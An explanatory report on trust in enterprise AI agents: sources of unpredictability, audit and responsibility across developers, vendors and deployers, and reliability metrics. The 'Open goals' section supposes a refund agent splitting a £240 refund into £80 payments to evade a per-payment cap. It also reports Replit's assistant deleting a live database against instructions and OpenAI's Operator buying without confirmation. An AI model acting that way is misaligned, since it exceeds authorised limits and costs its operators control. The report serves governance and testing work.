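# Trust in unpredictable AI systems: validation, audit trails and responsibility for errors in organisations

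## Enterprise AI systems and the organisations behind them

An enterprise AI system is software built around a machine-learning model that an organisation uses on its own customers, staff or records. Banks use such systems to draft credit assessments, and shops use them to answer complaints. A growing number also approve payments, cancel orders and edit databases. Unlike most older business software, these systems can treat the same case differently from one run to the next, after a slight change of wording, or after an update to one of their parts. An organisation that depends on one has to decide how far to trust results it cannot fully predict, and on what evidence. Someone also has to answer to the person affected when a result is wrong.

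### Models, language models and agents

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Engineers choose the function's general form but don't set the parameters by hand. Instead, they run a training procedure that repeatedly adjusts them until the outputs fit a large set of examples. A bank's fraud model, for instance, takes the amount, place and time of a card payment and produces a score. Its parameters come from training on past payments that people had already marked as genuine or fraudulent.

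A large language model is a machine-learning model, often with billions of parameters, that calculates how likely each possible next word or word fragment is to follow a given text. The software around the model picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again until the reply is complete. The choice often involves some chance, which is one reason answers vary. The organisation that trains the model, called its developer, first trains it on an enormous quantity of writing. It then trains the model further on examples of good answers and ratings of answers, so that the most likely continuation of a question is usually an answer to it.

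An AI agent is an AI system that acts through software tools as well as producing text. People in the field have not settled on a stricter definition. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), describes agents as usually able to plan, make decisions and act with some independence over several steps towards a user's goal. The model receives a request and a description of each available tool. It may respond with a short structured line that names a tool and the input for it, such as an order number to look up. Ordinary software reads the line, performs the lookup and adds the result to the text, and the model runs again on the longer text. This repeats until the model outputs a final answer. The surrounding program, not the model, accesses the order database or bank account, and it does so based on the model's output.

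### A refund agent and its parts

A retailer that receives 10,000 refund requests a month might use an AI agent to handle them. The agent runs on a model made by one company, the developer. It is part of a customer-service product that a second company, the vendor, built on that model and sells to many shops. The retailer is the deployer because it uses the system to serve its own customers. The agent can pay refunds up to a fixed limit without approval, and larger claims go to an employee.

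The model is only one part of this system. Each request reaches it with a page or more of plain-language instructions that set out the agent's role, its goal and what it must not do. The vendor wrote some of these instructions for all its clients, and the retailer added its own. The model's parameters do not contain what a particular customer bought, so for each request the product also retrieves the order, perhaps the customer's earlier messages, and any relevant passages of the returns policy that a search finds. The model can call tools that look up orders, search the policy, issue refunds, send messages and pass a case to a person. Permissions determine what each tool will do when called. For example, the refund tool rejects any amount above the limit. A logging component should record all of this as it happens.

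IMDA distinguishes between an agent's range of actions and its autonomy. The range of actions depends on the agent's tools and permissions. Autonomy is how far the agent can decide for itself how to reach its goal, and it depends on the agent's instructions and how often a human intervenes. The two can vary independently, so an agent with wide access may still need approval at every step. Deployers can set the level of autonomy for each task. Dayos, a Singapore company in IMDA's case studies, lets its IT-support agent handle password resets and similar requests, about 60% of tickets, without an engineer. For another 30%, the agent diagnoses the fault and an engineer approves the fix. The agent is not allowed to handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

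It therefore makes little sense to ask whether a model or a vendor's product is reliable in general. Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, argue for assessing the deployment: a particular model version with its configuration, tools, credentials, operating environment and accountable owner, at a particular time. Their example is a product running in a sealed test environment with read-only access. Giving it live credentials changes the risk, even though the vendor has changed nothing. On this view, a vendor's test results are useful evidence but cannot replace evidence about the retailer's own set-up.

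### Two customers, one policy

In January, two customers ask the retailer for refunds. Both bought the same coat on the same day in December, both coats are unworn, and both requests fall within the retailer's extended holiday returns period. The agent refunds one customer and refuses the other.

Suppose first that the retailer had used an ordinary refund program. A programmer would have written its steps: find the order, count the days since delivery, compare the count with the returns period, and pay or refuse. After the complaint, an engineer could run both orders through the code and find the line that treated them differently, perhaps because one date was in an unexpected format. Correcting that line would prevent the same error in every later case.

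The agent has no such line, because the model generates the steps afresh for each request from a goal and a policy written in ordinary language. For one customer, the agent may look up the order, search the policy, find the holiday extension and issue a refund. For the other, it may find only the standard 30-day rule, or not search at all, and politely refuse. An engineer with access to the model would find a vast array of numbers, none of them a step about returns. Rewording the instructions might make the mistake rarer, but nobody can tell from the new wording whether it has gone. IMDA says that holding people accountable is difficult because an agent's actions emerge from interactions "instead of fixed logic".

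In practice the difference is one of degree. Large conventional systems can baffle their own engineers for weeks, and IMDA notes that most agents used in business combine fixed rules with some autonomy. The refund limit is a fixed rule in the payment tool's code, so the model's output cannot override it. If the limit were only written in the agent's instructions, it would be more text for the model to process. IMDA advises organisations to prefer coded limits where they can. But the refund limit protects only the retailer's money. It stops excessive payments but does not prevent wrongful refusals. A refusal needs no permission and triggers no error message, so the second customer's case closed normally in the software.

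The retailer gave up written steps because customers explain their requests in their own words. A customer might write that the coat was a present, the receipt is lost, and they would take a different size if there is one. A language model can connect such a message to a policy that a programmer would have needed hundreds of rules to apply. Where requests arrive through a form with five boxes, that advantage mostly disappears, and IMDA's observation that fixed workflows suit some tasks better than agents probably applies.

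The invented case is plausible. *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), guidance from the UK's Competition and Markets Authority, includes a worked example of an agent that handles refund requests but is "not always taking into account" the shop's extended returns policy. This intermittent error is harder to detect than if the agent ignored the extension every time, which the shop would notice within days.

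### Who can see and change what

Several parties stand between the developer's training run and the customer who is refused a refund, and each has only a partial view. The arrangement for the refund agent might look like this, although contracts vary and a retailer with more bargaining power may obtain more.

| Party | Can see | Can change |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The model, its training data and its own test results; little of the retailer's policy or of what followed from a reply | The model, and how long older versions stay available |
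| Vendor | Its own instructions, search and tool connections; customer conversations as far as the contract allows | The product, including which model version it runs on |
| Deployer (the retailer) | Orders, policy, complaints, and whatever records the vendor supplies | The policy text, the permissions, the payment limit, and whether to use the agent at all |
| Employee | The cases that reach their desk | The outcome of those cases |
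| Affected person (the customer) | Their own messages and the replies | The wording of their request, and whether to complain |

Knowledge and control are split between different parties. The refused customer has the most reason to investigate but the least information, since she cannot know that someone in her position got the money. The developer could change the behaviour of every product that runs on its model, but its staff will probably never hear about the coat. The retailer is in between. IMDA warns deployers in this position that it can be hard to establish what information an outside company's agent draws on, what it infers from a conversation and how it stores data.

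Real chains are often longer. IMDA's version has separate roles for companies that host agent platforms and companies that supply individual tools. Chains can also be shorter, because one organisation may hold several roles. A bank that builds an agent for its own staff is both vendor and deployer. Employees are also starting to build agents themselves. Hsu and colleagues cite the bank BNY, which reports that 20,000 employees are building agents on its internal platform.

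The parts also change while the system is in service. Marshall (2026), in *Swapping AI models is easier said than done*, reports a VentureBeat survey of people who work on AI at companies with at least 100 employees. In the survey, 47% said their company had replaced the model inside a working AI system in the previous year while keeping the application around it. Among respondents whose companies had made such a swap, 70% said it took a few weeks or more of extra engineering, and only 13% described it as close to a configuration change. These companies made the swap themselves, but when a vendor replaces the model inside a product, the retailer may learn of it from a release note or from its customers. Hsu and colleagues make the general point that a deployment can move outside its intended bounds without anyone at the institution deciding that it should.

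### How common such systems are

AI use is more common among large American firms than among businesses overall, and less common in retail. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), 19.8% of American businesses were using AI in some business function in early May 2026, compared with around 14% of retailers. Among firms with 250 or more employees, the share had reached 40.7% by October, based on an average of six successive surveys that Willison (2026) charted in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* from the Bureau's later data.

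Those figures cover AI of every kind, not just agents. *The state of AI in 2026*, the consultancy McKinsey's yearly survey (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), found that 40% of respondents from organisations with revenue above $1 billion said they were scaling agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Among smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%. "Scaling" is a loose term, and respondents decide for themselves whether it applies. Many of these agents hand their work to a person before it takes effect. According to Hsu and colleagues, agents at the bank DBS draft corporate credit assessments for about 1,500 employees, and the payments company Stripe merges more than 1,300 agent-written code changes a week after human review. By contrast, nobody reviews what the retailer's agent does below its limit.

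Recorded failures are rising too. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI systems caused or nearly caused harm, lists 362 incidents for 2025, up from 233 for 2024, according to Stanford HAI's annual survey of the field, the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). A separate OECD monitor, which automatically gathers cases from news reports in several languages, reached a monthly peak of 435 cases in January 2026.

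These counts do not measure how often business systems fail. Human editors select the database's cases, largely from English-language and prominent coverage, so a minor error affecting two customers would be unlikely to appear. The examples that Stanford HAI describes are a chatbot's hate speech, romance scams with faked videos and cloned shop websites. Stanford HAI also found that agent deployment in 2025 was in single digits in nearly all business functions, so most of that year's incidents probably had other causes. In surveys by Stanford HAI and McKinsey, the share of organisations reporting any AI incident was 8% in both 2024 and 2025, but among those with incidents, the share with three to five rose from 30% to 50%. An organisation can report only the errors it has noticed, and a wrongful refusal that looks like a normal closed case is easy to miss.

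### Questions that one refusal raises

If the refused customer complains and an employee finds the other customer's refund, the retailer's managers will want to know whether they could have found the fault before release. Testers might well have tried one holiday return, seen the agent issue the refund, and tested no further. A single success shows that the agent can apply the extension, but not how often it does.

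They will also want to reconstruct what happened. Besides the two conversations, they will need records of which model version was running, what instructions it had that day and which policy passages the search returned for each customer. Some of those records, if they exist at all, belong to the vendor.

The refusal may have been a stray error or part of a pattern. If the agent wrongly refuses one request in 200, that affects 50 customers a month, most of whom may accept the answer. The errors may also affect some groups more than others, such as people who write in a second language, and no single case would reveal this.

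Finally, someone has to answer for the refusal. According to the CMA, a business is responsible for what its AI agent does in the same way as for what an employee does, even if another company designed or supplied the agent. The customer can therefore take the complaint to the retailer, but this doesn't settle whether the retailer, the vendor or the developer was at fault, or who should bear the cost.

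## Why the behaviour of AI systems is hard to predict

People call an AI system unpredictable for several unrelated reasons. The retailer's agent might answer the same message in two ways, or change its decision when a customer rewords a request. It might handle a complicated three-parcel order correctly and then misread a date, or behave differently in March than in February. These problems have different causes, so fixing one may not fix the others. For example, if the retailer has its vendor turn off the randomness, most of the unpredictability will remain.

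### Random sampling

The most familiar cause is deliberate: the element of chance in the choice of each next word. The model gives every candidate a score. (Engineers call the candidates, whether words or fragments, tokens.) A formula called softmax converts the scores into probabilities, and the software draws one word according to them. If word *i* has the score *z*ᵢ, its probability is

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) ÷ Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

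where exp is the exponential function, the sum runs over all the candidates, and *T* is the temperature, a number that sets how much chance enters the choice.

Suppose a reply has reached "Your refund has been" and only three words can follow: "approved" with a score of 2, "refused" with 1 and "delayed" with 0. At temperature 1, the exponentials of these scores are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. "Approved" therefore has a probability of 7.39 ÷ 11.11, or 66.5%. Lowering the temperature widens the relative gaps between the words' probabilities, and raising it narrows them.

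| Temperature | approved | refused | delayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% |
| 1 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |
| 2 | 50.6% | 30.7% | 18.6% |

In a working refund agent, the order details and policy already in the text would usually put one word far ahead. But at temperature 1, if its only rival is eight points behind, that rival would be chosen in about three of every 10,000 requests. *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes two common ways to exclude such unlikely words. The software can keep only a fixed number of the most probable candidates (top-k), or only the smallest group whose combined probability exceeds a chosen threshold (top-p).

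The formula is undefined at a temperature of zero, because it divides by the temperature. Engineers use "temperature 0" to mean skipping the draw and always taking the highest-scoring word, also called greedy decoding. Deployers have often chosen this setting to get repeatable answers, but some major models no longer allow it. According to Google's guide for programmers, its service ignores temperature, top-p and top-k from Gemini 3.6 Flash onwards, and future models will reject requests that contain them. OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many companies' models, reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 also ignores all three. Google advises programmers who want more determinism to write explicit rules into the instructions. Such rules may make the right word more likely to be drawn, but the draw is still random.

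### Arithmetic that depends on server load

Even on models that have a temperature setting, choosing 0 does not guarantee the same answer each time a request is repeated. Anthropic warned in its documentation for earlier models that at 0 "the results will not be fully deterministic". Much of the remaining variation comes from rounding.

Computers store most fractions and very large numbers in a floating-point format, which keeps a limited number of significant digits plus an exponent. Adding a tiny number to a huge one can therefore lose the tiny one, so the order of addition can change the result. In the programming language Python, (0.1 + 1e20) − 1e20 gives 0, where 1e20 means 1 followed by twenty zeros, because the 0.1 is lost in the first addition. With the brackets moved, 0.1 + (1e20 − 1e20) gives 0.1.

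A language model's scores come from long sums, and the order in which the computer adds them up depends on how busy the server is. Horace He of the AI company Thinking Machines Lab explains the connection in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025). To make better use of the hardware, a server collects requests that arrive at about the same time and processes them together in a batch. The retailer's request may run alone at three in the morning and alongside sixty others at noon. Small programs called kernels carry out the additions on a graphics chip (GPU), whose many cores work in parallel. A large batch contains enough separate sums to give every core whole ones. With a small batch, some cores would sit idle, so a kernel may split each sum into parts, hand them to several cores and combine the subtotals. Grouping the same numbers differently can change the last digits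 of the result.

Rounding differences usually go unnoticed because the highest-scoring word stays highest. They can change the output when two words have nearly equal scores. Joshi and colleagues imagine a model completing "The recipe calls for sugar, flour, and", with "eggs" at 0.500 and "butter" at 0.499. A rounding difference could reverse their order. The model would then continue from a different text, and the rest of the reply may differ greatly.

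An AI system can answer the same question differently because the server processes it in a batch with other customers' requests, and the batch can affect the answer. Given exactly the same batch, the server produces exactly the same outputs, but a customer cannot see the other requests, so the answer seems to vary for no reason. Many engineers had attributed this variation to parallel cores finishing in an unpredictable order. Thinking Machines Lab showed that this explanation is largely wrong by repeating one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU and getting a result identical to the bit every time.

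To measure the effect, the company sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 to Qwen3-235B, a downloadable model, and generated 1,000 tokens each time. The model produced 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. They then diverged, with 992 giving Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Both are true, so the experiment shows how easily texts diverge but provides little evidence about errors. The company then substituted kernels that add in the same order whatever the batch size, a property called batch invariance, and all 1,000 replies were identical. The new kernels were slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the ordinary software, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version and 42 seconds after an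 improvement to one kernel.

Server load can change a model's answers as well as its wording. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-30B-A3B 1,319 school mathematics problems at three levels of server load, with the model always choosing the highest-scoring word. The text changed with the load on 790 problems and the final answer on 33. The number of correct answers stayed between 1,236 and 1,240, because most of the changes cancelled out or replaced one wrong answer with another. If refund decisions behaved in the same way, a retailer that monitored only its average results would not notice the changes, although about one customer in 40 could have received a different decision at a busier hour.

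Preventing this variation now slows systems down less than it used to. In tests by Xin and colleagues, the deterministic modes of two widely used serving programs took between 1.67 and 10.3 times as long per token as the normal modes. Their own method took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, describes batch-invariant kernels with "minimal performance overhead" as part of the model's design. Deployers who need repeatable answers will probably find them easier to buy, provided that a company in their supply chain offers them.

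However, the method in *Detent* guarantees matching outputs only within one deployment, with the same model and settings. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that greedy decoding can give different outputs on different types and numbers of GPUs. In *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026), Cooper, Jeong and colleagues say that accuracy in that earlier study varied by up to 9% on a set of competition mathematics problems, across 12 combinations of hardware and batch size. If a cloud provider moves the retailer's traffic to newer chips, some answers could therefore change even though the model stays the same. Cooper and colleagues wrote kernels that gave identical results on three generations of Nvidia chips, but these cover only the model's linear layers, which account for most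 of the calculation.

A model can give different answers to the same prompt, so some users query it once and reuse the output. For an insurance case study in *Advanced Applications of Generative AI in Actuarial Science*, Hatzesberger and Nonneman (2025) saved the model's raw outputs so that every later calculation started from the same text, which made their analysis repeatable.

### Sensitivity to wording

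Even if the model always gave the same output for the same input, that would only partly help the retailer, because two customers rarely type exactly the same text. A reworded request is a different sequence of tokens and leads to different scores. Training makes the model more likely to treat "I'd like my money back" and "please refund me" alike, because people use them in similar contexts, but nothing guarantees that it will.

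*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) treats this weakness as a lack of robustness and measures it separately from consistency between runs. One of its examples is an agent that handles "cancel my subscription" but fails on "end my plan". The problem can also arise from changes the customer never sees, such as reordered fields in a database record or a renamed input to a tool. If an engineer changed the retailer's order database to write 3 January as 03/01, the agent might read a January delivery as a March one.

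Running one test message many times will not reveal how sensitive a model is to wording. Joshi and colleagues found that models which looked perfectly reliable on a standard wording often failed when the text was paraphrased, its instructions were reordered or it contained typing errors. In the case of the two coats in January, the refused customer may simply have described her purchase differently.

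### Uneven ability

People usually infer easy skills from difficult ones. They assume, for example, that an accountant who can consolidate the accounts of twelve subsidiaries can also add up a column. This inference is weaker for language models, because different things often make a task hard for them. Early models that could write a passable essay often miscounted the letters in a common word, because language models process tokens several letters long rather than individual letters. Newer models mostly avoid that mistake, but their performance on a task still depends on what their training covered and how the task is turned into text, and the deployer can see little of either.

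In the insurance study, Hatzesberger and Nonneman had GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, extract the injured body part and the cause from descriptions of workplace injuries. A claims clerk would probably find both tasks simple. On a sample of 100 claims, the model's output led to the right category for 91 of the body parts but only 83 of the causes. Chance may explain part of that gap, and there were 13 categories for causes but only eight for body parts. Even so, an insurer that had checked only the body parts would have been too confident about the causes.

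Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent that always fails on certain tasks can have the same average success rate as one that fails at random. If the refund agent fails on every order paid for with two cards, the retailer can send those orders to an employee, but it cannot do this if the failures are random. A more capable model will not necessarily help, since in the tests by Rabanser and colleagues, recent gains in ability brought only small gains in reliability.

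### Updates and changing inputs

Even a system with none of these weaknesses at release could behave differently a month later. In *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?*, Lyu, Williams and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 people at 12 organisations who build agents for software engineering, then surveyed 80 more. They describe a "change nothing, change everything" effect, in which the provider updates the model and the agent starts to plan or use its tools differently, although the team has not changed its own code, instructions or tools. The VentureBeat survey found that companies often spend weeks on adjustments when they deliberately switch models, but they cannot plan that work for an update they are not told about.

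Joshi and colleagues note that a provider may put a new version behind an unchanged model name. OpenAI has offered its customers an identifier with each reply that helps them notice changes in the system. Where the provider allows it, a deployer can also request a dated version of the model, as Hatzesberger and Nonneman did. This keeps the model fixed until the provider retires that version, but it doesn't fix the rest of the text that the model receives.

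That text can change without anyone noticing. Cooper and colleagues found that the standard template for the Llama 3.2 model inserts a date into its hidden instructions. When their tests ran past midnight, up to 37.6% of prompts gave different outputs on different chips, where the outputs would otherwise have matched. The effect looked like a hardware problem until they identified the date and fixed it at one value. The refund agent cannot use a fixed date, because it needs today's date to count the days since delivery. Its requests tomorrow will therefore differ slightly from everything the testers tried. Additions to the returns policy can matter more. A new page about gift cards might push the holiday extension out of the search results, and the agent would then refuse valid claims in January.

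### Long chains of steps

Small failure rates add up when a task has many steps. If an agent succeeds at each step 99% of the time, and the steps are independent, it has about a 90% chance of completing ten steps without an error, but only about a 61% chance of completing 50 (0.99^50). To complete 95% of its 50-step tasks without an error, it would need a success rate of about 99.9% per step. A demonstration on short tasks can therefore be a poor guide to how an agent will perform on long ones.

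Real steps are seldom independent. Suppose one run in 100 begins with a misread order number and fails at every step, while the other 99 runs are flawless. The average step still succeeds 99% of the time, but so does the average run. Agents can also correct themselves. If this one repairs half of its failed steps, the success rate per step rises to 99.5% and the chance of completing all 50 steps rises to about 78%. The 61% figure is best read as a warning about long tasks, because a forecast for a particular agent would need its actual pattern of failures.

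If an error isn't corrected, later steps build on it, even though each of them can look fine by itself. For example, an agent that has the wrong order number may correctly look up the wrong coat, correctly apply the policy to it and send a polite, well-reasoned refusal.

Longer tasks also offer more ways to reach the same result. If two words are almost equally likely early on, the agent may look up the policy first in one run and the order first in another. Rabanser and colleagues measure how consistent these paths are separately from how consistent the outcomes are, because varying paths make compliance harder to check even when every customer gets the right decision.

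### Open goals

A retailer that instructs an AI agent to resolve a complaint has specified the goal but not the steps. Suppose the refund tool rejects any payment above £100, and a customer is owed £240. The retailer expects the agent to pass the case to an employee. The agent could instead resolve the complaint by issuing three payments of £80, each within the limit. The retailer meant to cap the total the agent could pay one person, but the code caps each payment.

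AI agents have gone beyond what their users authorised. Rabanser and colleagues cite an AI assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it, and OpenAI's Operator, which made a purchase without the user's confirmation. Better average performance on ordinary tasks would not have helped anyone predict these particular actions.

Testing for such routes is difficult because a tester has to think of them first. Limits on what the tools can do are more useful because they also block actions nobody has thought of. In the refund example, a cap on the total paid per order would stop three payments of £80 as well as six of £40.

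### Determinism and predictability

A deterministic system always gives the same output for the same input. People can tell in advance when a predictable system will succeed or fail. Two hypothetical systems show how much these two properties can differ.

A refund agent with a frozen model, batch-invariant kernels and no random sampling would always give the same answer to the same message. But if moving a comma can turn an approval into a refusal, and nobody has found a pattern in which commas matter, the retailer knows only how the agent will answer messages it has already tried. Almost every real message is new, so the agent is unpredictable in practice even though it is fully repeatable.

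Suppose a retailer used ordinary software that applied its returns policy perfectly, except that a random number generator made it refuse one valid request in 200 on average. Nobody could predict which customers it would refuse, but over 10,000 valid requests there would be between 36 and 64 wrongful refusals about 95% of the time. The retailer could staff an appeals desk to handle that number, or decide that the rate was unacceptable and withdraw the system.

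A known rate does not let a refused customer predict her own case, so a claim of predictability has to specify whether it applies to single decisions or monthly totals. Even a single decision can be predictable when the system is partly random. An agent that pays every valid claim and chooses only its wording at random is nondeterministic, yet each customer can foresee the outcome. Determinism is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for predictability.

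Joshi and colleagues give useful names to three properties people may want instead. Bitwise determinism means identical output down to the last bit. Distributional reproducibility means that the various outputs keep the same frequencies, as with the one-in-200 refusals. Semantic stability means that the meaning or the outcome stays the same while the words vary. Most of the retailer's customers need only semantic stability, which is missing in the agent whose outcome changes because of a comma.

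Bitwise determinism is still useful to engineers because it lets them replay a failure exactly while they look for its cause. Cooper and colleagues add that software teams need identical outputs in their automated tests to tell a real change in behaviour from numerical noise. Thinking Machines Lab therefore has good reason to treat nondeterminism as a fault worth fixing. But the fix removes only the effects of server load and, if the deployer also uses the same random draws each time, of sampling. The agent will remain as sensitive to wording as before, and could still split a payment into three.

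### When variation helps

Some tasks require variation. A shop that asks for ten product descriptions wants them to differ. Rabanser and colleagues accept that taking the same path every time may be undesirable in open-ended creative work, and they allow evaluators to leave the measure of path consistency out of the consistency score.

Variation can also improve accuracy. Joshi and colleagues point to self-consistency, a method in which a model works through a problem several times and the software takes the most common answer. Suppose a question has two possible answers and each attempt is right 70% of the time. If the attempts are independent, the majority answer from five attempts will be right about 84% of the time. If the five attempts were always identical, accuracy would stay at 70%. Attempts by one model tend to share some mistakes, so the real gain is usually smaller.

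Randomness can also help an agent that meets an obstacle. In a fully deterministic system, an agent that restarts a failed task from the same input will fail in the same way. With some randomness, it may try a better search term. Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* warns that temperatures below 1.0, which reduce randomness, may lead to looping or worse performance, particularly on complex mathematics and reasoning. Agents benefit too from being free to choose their own steps. If an order lookup fails, for example, the agent can search by the customer's email address instead. But the same freedom allowed it to split the £240 refund, so it is hard for a deployer to keep all of the benefit while excluding all of the risk.

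Joshi and colleagues argue against deterministic inference as a default because one fixed answer per prompt hides both the model's uncertainty and its rare failures. This is a strong argument against testing a system once at temperature 0 and trusting the result, but a weaker one against batch-invariant kernels, which leave the choice of sampling method open. Xin and colleagues ran models at temperature 1 with a fixed seed, the starting value for the random number generator. Three models each reproduced all 512 test outputs exactly when other requests shared the batch. A retailer could in principle let its agent vary its replies and still reproduce any of them later, if someone had stored the seed and the full input and could still run the same model on the same set-up.

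## Measuring whether a system behaves consistently

A retailer that cannot predict each of its agent's answers can still measure how the agent behaves over many of them. Developers usually summarise such tests as average accuracy, the share of tasks an agent completed correctly, often from a single attempt at each. A deployer cannot tell from this number whether the agent would succeed on the same task tomorrow, or whether its failures follow a pattern.

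### Two agents with 90% accuracy

Suppose the retailer runs two refund agents many times on each of 100 sample requests, and both make the right decision in 90% of runs. One agent is patchy: it gets 90 requests right every time and the other ten wrong every time, because it misreads gift-card orders. The other is erratic. It can handle all 100 requests, but it fails about one run in ten on each, with no visible pattern.

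The retailer can send the patchy agent's gift-card orders to an employee, but no such rule exists for the erratic agent. If eight customers send the same request, the patchy agent would give all eight the same decision, while the chance that the erratic agent gives all eight the right decision is 0.9⁸, or about 43%.

Researchers write pass^k for the chance that *k* attempts at a task all succeed, and pass@k for the chance that at least one does. The patchy agent's pass^8 and pass@8 are both 90%. The erratic agent's are 43% and almost 100%, so its developer could make it look poor or nearly perfect by choosing which figure to publish.

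The patchy agent is easier to manage but not necessarily fairer, since it fails customers with gift cards however often they ask. Majority voting could help the erratic agent. With five independent runs per request, the majority answer would be right about 99% of the time, at roughly five times the cost. Voting would not help the patchy agent. A retailer that knows only that its agent is right 90% of the time cannot tell which remedy it needs.

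### Outcome consistency

Rabanser and colleagues propose twelve measures of reliability in four dimensions. Consistency is how similarly an agent behaves on repeated runs, and robustness is how well it copes with changed conditions. Predictability is how well the agent's stated confidence indicates whether it has succeeded. They define the fourth dimension, safety, narrowly as how closely an agent keeps to its rules and how little harm results when it breaks them.

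They took these dimensions from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, where reliability traditionally means the probability that a system will work without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. They argue that engineers cannot yet apply this definition to AI agents, because there is no agreement on what counts as a failure and nobody can list the requests and conditions an agent will meet. They offer their measures as a workable substitute for now.

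To find outcome consistency, a tester runs each task several times and records *p*, the share of runs that succeeded. The score for *T* tasks is

*C* = (1/*T*) Σₜ (2*p*ₜ − 1)²

The formula comes from the variance of a pass-or-fail result, *p*(1 − *p*), which is largest, at ¼, when half the runs succeed. Dividing the variance by that maximum and subtracting the result from 1 gives 1 − 4*p*(1 − *p*), which equals (2*p* − 1)². A task therefore scores 1 if its runs all succeed or all fail, and 0 if they split evenly. The patchy agent scores 1 on all 100 requests, so its consistency is 1. The erratic agent has *p* = 0.9 on every request, so its consistency is 0.8², or 0.64.

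At a given accuracy, an agent's consistency score is lowest when its failures are spread evenly over all tasks. An agent with accuracy *a* therefore scores at least (2*a* − 1)², which is 0.36 at 80% accuracy, 0.64 at 90% and 0.96 at 99%.

Outcome consistency has to be read alongside accuracy, because an agent that fails every task in every run also scores 1, even if it fails differently each time. If a customer is owed £240 and the agent pays £24 in one run and £2,400 in the next, both runs count as failures.

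A small number of runs also makes agents look more consistent than they are, because a few runs can agree by luck. With five runs per task, an agent that succeeds half the time would score 0.2 on average instead of 0, and the erratic agent would score about 0.71. According to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the research team's online results page, an early draft of the study made agents look less consistent than they were, because its formula gave zero to every task with mixed results. The team replaced the formula after four readers pointed out the mistake, so consistency scores from the draft are not comparable with the final ones.

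The overall consistency score averages outcome consistency with two other measures. One covers which types of action an agent chooses and in what order. The other covers resources such as time and cost, which can vary a great deal between runs of the same request.

### Rewording, confidence and harm

Prompt robustness compares accuracy on reworded requests with accuracy on the originals:

*R* = min(accuracy on reworded requests ÷ accuracy on original requests, 1)

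If the refund agent is right on 90% of the original requests and 72% of the reworded ones, it scores 0.8. The formula uses only totals, so opposite changes cancel out. If rewording turned ten right decisions into wrong ones and ten wrong ones into right ones, the score would be 1, although 20 customers would have received a different answer. Rabanser and colleagues calculate similar ratios for tools that fail and for data that arrives in an altered format.

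To measure calibration, a tester asks the agent after each task how confident it is, and sorts the tasks into groups with similar confidence. For each group *b*, the tester compares average confidence, *c*, with the share of tasks that succeeded, *y*. Calibration is 1 minus the average gap, with each group weighted by its number of tasks, *n*, out of *N* in total:

*P* = 1 − Σ_b (*n*_b/*N*) |*y*_b − *c*_b|

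An agent that states 95% confidence on every task and succeeds on 75% of them has a gap of 0.20, so its calibration is 0.80.

Discrimination is how well confidence separates successes from failures. It equals the probability that the agent was more confident about a randomly chosen success than about a randomly chosen failure, or P(*c*_success > *c*_failure). A coin flip would give 0.5. A retailer that wants to send doubtful cases to employees needs discrimination more than calibration. An agent that is right 90% of the time and always states 90% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help the retailer find the wrong decisions. Rabanser and colleagues combine both properties in the Brier score, which they define as 1 minus the average squared difference between confidence and result, counting a success as 1 and a failure as 0.

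The safety score combines how often an agent breaks a rule with how serious the breaches are:

*S* = 1 − (1 − compliance) × (1 − harm score)

Compliance is the share of tasks with no breach. The harm score is 1 minus the average severity of the breaches, with low severity counted as 0.25, medium as 0.5 and high as 1. Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* reports on an OpenAI model working as a simulated airline's customer-service agent. Its compliance was 0.936 and its harm score 0.400, so its safety score was 1 − 0.064 × 0.6, or 0.96. It scored this high even though it broke a rule in about one task in 16 and the average breach was more than medium in severity. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an average could hide rare but disastrous failures.

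### Fifteen models and two sets of tasks

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. The newest are GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. The study used two benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for comparing AI systems. GAIA has 165 questions that an agent must answer by browsing the web, reading files and running code. τ-bench simulates customer service, so it is closer to the retailer's case. The agent talks to a simulated airline passenger, follows a written policy, and changes bookings or issues refunds. It succeeds if the database ends up in the correct state.

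The researchers used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, because an earlier review had found wrong answers or ambiguous instructions in the other 24. According to Princeton's *Provider* page for Google, Gemini 2.5 Pro had an outcome consistency of 0.48 on the original set and 0.66 on the corrected one, and its calibration rose from 0.56 to 0.77. Faulty tests can evidently make an agent look less reliable than it is. In GAIA, agents could find the correct answers in a file in their working folder or on websites that hosted copies of the benchmark, so the team blocked these routes before producing its final results.

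Each agent attempted every task five times, at temperature 0 where the model supported it. Another model, GPT-4o, wrote five reworded versions of each task that imitated hurried typing, with abbreviations, fragments and small mistakes. In separate runs, the researchers introduced faults such as timeouts into 20% of tool calls, or changed date formats and field names. GPT-4o also judged from the transcripts whether the agent had broken any rules, which saves labour but adds another source of error.

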